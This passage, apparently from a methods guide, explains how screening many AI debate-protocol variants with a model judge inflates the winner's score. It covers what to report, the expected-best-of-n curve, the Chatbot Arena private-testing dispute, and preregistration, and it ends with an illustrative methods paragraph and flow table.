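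These two debaters are the closest the study comes to testing rejected variants on people. No experiment compared a low-ranked debater with the best-of-16 debater on the same questions with human judges, so the study can't show how much of the winner's lead carried over to them. It gives good evidence that debate beat consultancy for these judges, but much weaker evidence that people needed the debater the model judge preferred.

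The final test could have included the missing comparison. Human judges were equally accurate with static and interactive debate, and each format had about 238 judgements. The team could have replaced interactive debate with static debates by GPT-4-Turbo without best-of-N sampling, which its main judge had ranked eleventh of the 20. If the judgements were independent, the test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points between the winner and this mid-ranked rival, but it would probably have missed a gap of 2 or 3 points.

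## Reporting how the tested protocol was chosen

Khan and colleagues published enough detail for readers to check much of their selection process, though not the number of prompts they tried. They plotted their main results twice, once from the final test alone and once from all 3,315 judgements, including those from the pilots, and the two sets of results are similar.

A reader of such a study may want to know how accurate people are with the protocol or how far to trust the screening that picked it, and the two questions require different information.

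### What readers need to interpret the human result

The numbers in this table come from the running example and the earlier calculations, except where the table gives its own assumptions.

| What to report | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Questions, transcripts and judges used in more than one stage | Reusing an easy set of questions can add about 1 point to the winner's human score. |
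| Every human pilot, with its date, its size and what changed afterwards | A team that tests five equally good versions on 400 judgements each and reports the best overstates its accuracy by about 2.5 points. |
| The selection rule and the date when the team fixed it | If two rules pick different finalists, the team can test both and then present the rule whose finalist did better. With 480 judgements on each, this adds about 1 point. |
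| The planned number of judgements | A team that checks the results after each fifth of the data, and stops as soon as p < 0.05, raises its false positive rate from 5% to 14%. |
| Results for every finalist, outcome and subgroup | The best of five finalists with 160 judgements each looks about 3.5 points better than it is. |
| The number of questions and people, as well as judgements | If ten people judge each of 40 questions, a simple calculation can make the standard error half as large as it should be. |
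| How many versions of the baseline the team tried | A heavily tuned protocol can beat an untuned one that is just as good. |

The last row is easy to overlook because the human measurement can be sound. Suppose a team tries 20 variants of debate and only one of consultancy, and the average debate variant is as good as the consultancy variant. In the running example, the winning debate variant should still lead by about 1.3 points when tested on humans. The lead is real, but it comes from trying more variants, so it doesn't show that debate is the better protocol.

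The table leaves out the number of debate variants because screening more of them doesn't bias an independent human test. The screening history still matters, because another team can't tell from the winner's human score whether the model judge helped to find a good protocol or whether a variant picked at random would have done as well.

Readers also need to know how many complete attempts failed. Suppose a team runs the whole process five times, with new variants and a new human test each time, and every winner is truly 1.3 points better than the baseline. If each measured difference has a standard error of 2 points, the team has about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant gain. A paper that describes only the successful attempt will report at least three times the true gain, even though each test was run properly.

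### What readers need to interpret the screening score

| What to report | What can go wrong if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The number of variants, including abandoned ones | Readers may take the winner's 80.5% at face value, which is about 3 points too high. |
| How the team generated the variants | Two hundred wordings of 20 designs look like 200 separate ideas. If an agent wrote each variant after seeing earlier scores, the usual corrections may be too small. |
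| The model judge, its exact version and its prompt | Nobody can repeat the screening or check the judge for biases. If the model changes halfway through, later variants may score higher only because they had a better judge. |
| Questions per variant, and whether variants shared them | Readers can't tell how noisy the scores are. With a true spread of 2 points, a lead of 5.5 points implies a true lead of about 2.5 if each variant had 400 questions, but only 1.2 if each had 128. |
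| Every variant's screening score | Readers can't estimate reliability, so they can't correct the winner's score themselves. |

Listing every variant's score is the most useful step, because readers can also get the number of variants and the average and spread of the scores from the list. The list needs little space, since twenty scores fit on one line of an appendix.

Readers also benefit from knowing what a team didn't run. Carro and colleagues publish a grid of the models that judged each protocol and mark every combination they left out. The grid shows that eight models judged debates but only Claude Sonnet 4 judged consultancies.

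### Plotting the best score against the number of variants

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed a way to report how much searching went into a result. They wrote about language-processing models, whose accuracy depends on training settings that researchers choose by trial and error. Their method estimates how good the best result would have been, on average, if the researchers had tried only n settings:

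expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v × [(share of scores ≤ v)ⁿ − (share of scores < v)ⁿ]

The bracketed term is the probability that v is the highest of n scores drawn at random from those the researchers already have, so they don't need to run new experiments.

Dodge and colleagues tried 50 settings for each of two film-review classifiers, a simple statistical model and a neural network. The neural network's best score was higher, at 40.5% to 39.8%. But with fewer than ten tries, the simple model had the higher expected score. Comparing only the best scores would hide the fact that the better choice depended on the number of tries.

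They also tried to reproduce published results for four models on another task. Matching the published accuracy took about 2 tries for the simplest baseline and 20 for the model the original paper proposed. With more tries, every model did substantially better than its published score, and the order of the models changed. A team that compares a tuned debate with an untuned consultancy likewise risks getting a ranking that would change if both were tuned.

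Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula's estimate is too low on average. The formula draws scores with replacement, so it can pick the same one twice and miss the best. With 20 scores and n = 20, it misses the highest score 36% of the time. Tang and colleagues instead average the highest score over every possible set of n different trials, which removes the bias. In their simulations with 50 trials, nominal 95% bootstrap confidence intervals for the expected best score contained the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

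The curve has a more serious limitation for protocol screening, because it includes luck. This table shows the expected results for the running example, assuming a judge correlation of 0.5 and an average human accuracy of 83%. All figures except the number of variants are percentages.

| Variants tried | Highest screening score | Winner's score on new questions | Winner's accuracy with people |
|---|---|---|---|
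| 1 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 83.0 |
| 5 | 78.4 | 76.6 | 83.8 |
| 10 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 84.0 |
| 20 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 84.3 |

A team using the method of Dodge and colleagues would plot the second column, which rises by 5.5 points while human accuracy rises by 1.3. That column would rise by about 4 points even with 20 identical variants. The team should plot the shrunken estimates beside this curve.

Few researchers at the time reported even how many settings they had tried. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a major 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number tried and 8% gave the range searched.

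### The dispute over private tests on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents a case in which the public saw the winners but not the other candidates. On Chatbot Arena, developers could test several unreleased models under anonymous labels and choose which to release after seeing the scores. By the paper's count, Meta tested 27 private models between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in the same period. Models on a separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also enters models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

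In the paper's simulation, the best of 20 private versions scored about 50 points higher than a single submission, enough to win about 57% of votes against it. A summary elsewhere in the paper contradicts this, giving a gain of about 100 points from only 10 versions. Arena, the site's operator, replied that the bias is only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and that it disappears as new votes arrive.

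The two figures measure different things. The operator's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that an earlier version of the simulation mixed luck with true differences between models. It argued that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The reply's simulation used identical models, so any gain was due to luck.

Both figures could be right under the bell-curve formula. With 3,000 votes and no ties, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models should look about 14 points too good, close to the operator's 11. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires the ratings to have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each version had 3,000 votes, luck would explain only about 3 of the 50 points. The rest would come from true differences between versions, whose size Singh and colleagues had to assume because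 they couldn't see the private scores.

They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. Arena is right, but noise is enough to cause a winner's curse. With confidence intervals of about 21 points on either side, reporting only the higher of the two scores overstates the model's rating by about 6 points on average.

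Arena also denied that private testing was a secret policy or favoured large companies. It pointed to rules published by LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, that limited the public leaderboard to publicly released models. It said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* later reported totals of more than 300 pre-release tests and over 400 public models.

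Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena chose to rely on new votes instead. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a privately tested model's score stays "preliminary" until the model has enough votes cast after its release. Developers can still test several versions and withdraw them, and the rules don't require anyone to publish the withdrawn versions' scores.

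New votes can correct the winner's score, just as new human judgements can correct a protocol's. But someone comparing two developers still can't tell whether one has better models in general or just tried more versions.

### When nobody kept count

Researchers often revise prompts informally, for example by changing a sentence, reading three transcripts and changing it back. Dodge and colleagues call manual tuning the least reproducible kind of search, and add that it is usually impossible to measure how much past experience helped narrow the options. Researchers may therefore be unable to give an exact count of the variants they considered.

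A rough count is usually good enough, because the expected luck grows slowly with the number of variants. If all the variants are equally good and each is scored on 400 questions, a team that tried 40 but counted only 20 would underestimate the luck by 0.7 points. A team can count the distinct prompts in its logs and report "at least 34 variants", with a note that the count leaves out prompts someone tried by hand.

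A small team can keep these records with little extra work, because the script that runs a screening stage already handles every prompt, question and verdict and can save them with the date and the judge's version. The running example produces only 8,000 verdicts. If an agent writes the variants, its log should include every resubmission of an unchanged variant, since each one is another chance at a lucky score.

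A script won't record why the team abandoned an idea or changed a prompt after a pilot. Dodge and colleagues cite *Winner's Curse?*, a 2018 paper by Sculley and others that recommends keeping a time-stamped document of results throughout a project. A few dated lines after each pilot would be enough to record these reasons.

### Fixing the plan before the human test

Preregistration means depositing a study's plan in a time-stamped archive before collecting the data. A team that screens protocols can preregister after choosing its finalist and before starting the final human test, so the screening can remain exploratory. The plan should specify the finalist, the baseline, the main comparison, the number of judgements and the rules for excluding judges. The team can depart from the plan if it reports doing so.

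The plan should also say which effect the sample size is meant to detect. Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 participants for 80% power to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs. Because they reported this, readers can tell that they didn't base the calculation on the gap between debate and consultancy.

A team can register a prediction too, as Han and Kim did. In the running example, the team might predict a human lead of 0.5 to 2.0 points. If several such predictions are badly wrong, the model judge is probably a poor guide to human accuracy.

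Preregistration is less convincing for experiments with model judges. These experiments can finish in hours, so a team could run one, look at the result and then register the plan as if it had come first. This is harder to hide with a human study, because the recruitment platform keeps dated records.

With a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan. This would suit tests of finalists, since a test of ordinary size will probably miss a gain of 1 or 2 points, and null results often go unpublished. But review can take months, and the debater model may be out of date by then. Preregistering a plan is quicker but doesn't guarantee publication.

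### A sample methods paragraph and flow table

This paragraph uses invented dates and human results for the running example. The confidence interval assumes that a third of the variance in human verdicts comes from the questions.

> We wrote 23 variants of debate by hand between 2 and 6 March and abandoned three because their debaters kept conceding. Model X (version 2.1, temperature 0, prompt in the appendix) judged each of the other 20 on a separate set of 400 questions. We had decided on 6 March, before seeing any scores, to test the highest-scoring variant on people. The scores averaged 75.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The winner, V7, scored 80.5%, or 77.5% after shrinkage. On 12 March, we ran one human pilot of 40 judgements to check the website. We changed no prompts afterwards and excluded the pilot data. We registered our plan on 16 March and began the final test two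 days later. We compared V7 with V1, our starting prompt, on 480 new questions. Each of 960 new participants judged one new debate. Accuracy was 84.4% with V7 and 82.9% with V1, a difference of 1.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.4 to 5.3). We tested no other variants on people and made no other comparisons. The appendix lists all 20 screening scores.

The flow table accounts for all 23 variants. Scores are percentages.

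| Variants | What happened to them | Screening score | Shrunken estimate | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 abandoned | Debaters kept conceding | None | None | Not tested |
| 18 others | Dropped after screening | 69.5 to 79.0 | 72.5 to 76.8 | Not tested |
| V1 | Baseline in the human test | 75.0 | 75.0 | 82.9 (398 of 480) |
| V7 | Highest screening score | 80.5 | 77.5 | 84.4 (405 of 480) |

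V7's lead over V1 is 5.5 points in the screening, 2.5 after shrinkage and 1.5 with people. Readers need the row for V1 to see that the lead falls, because V7's own accuracy is higher with people than with the model judge.
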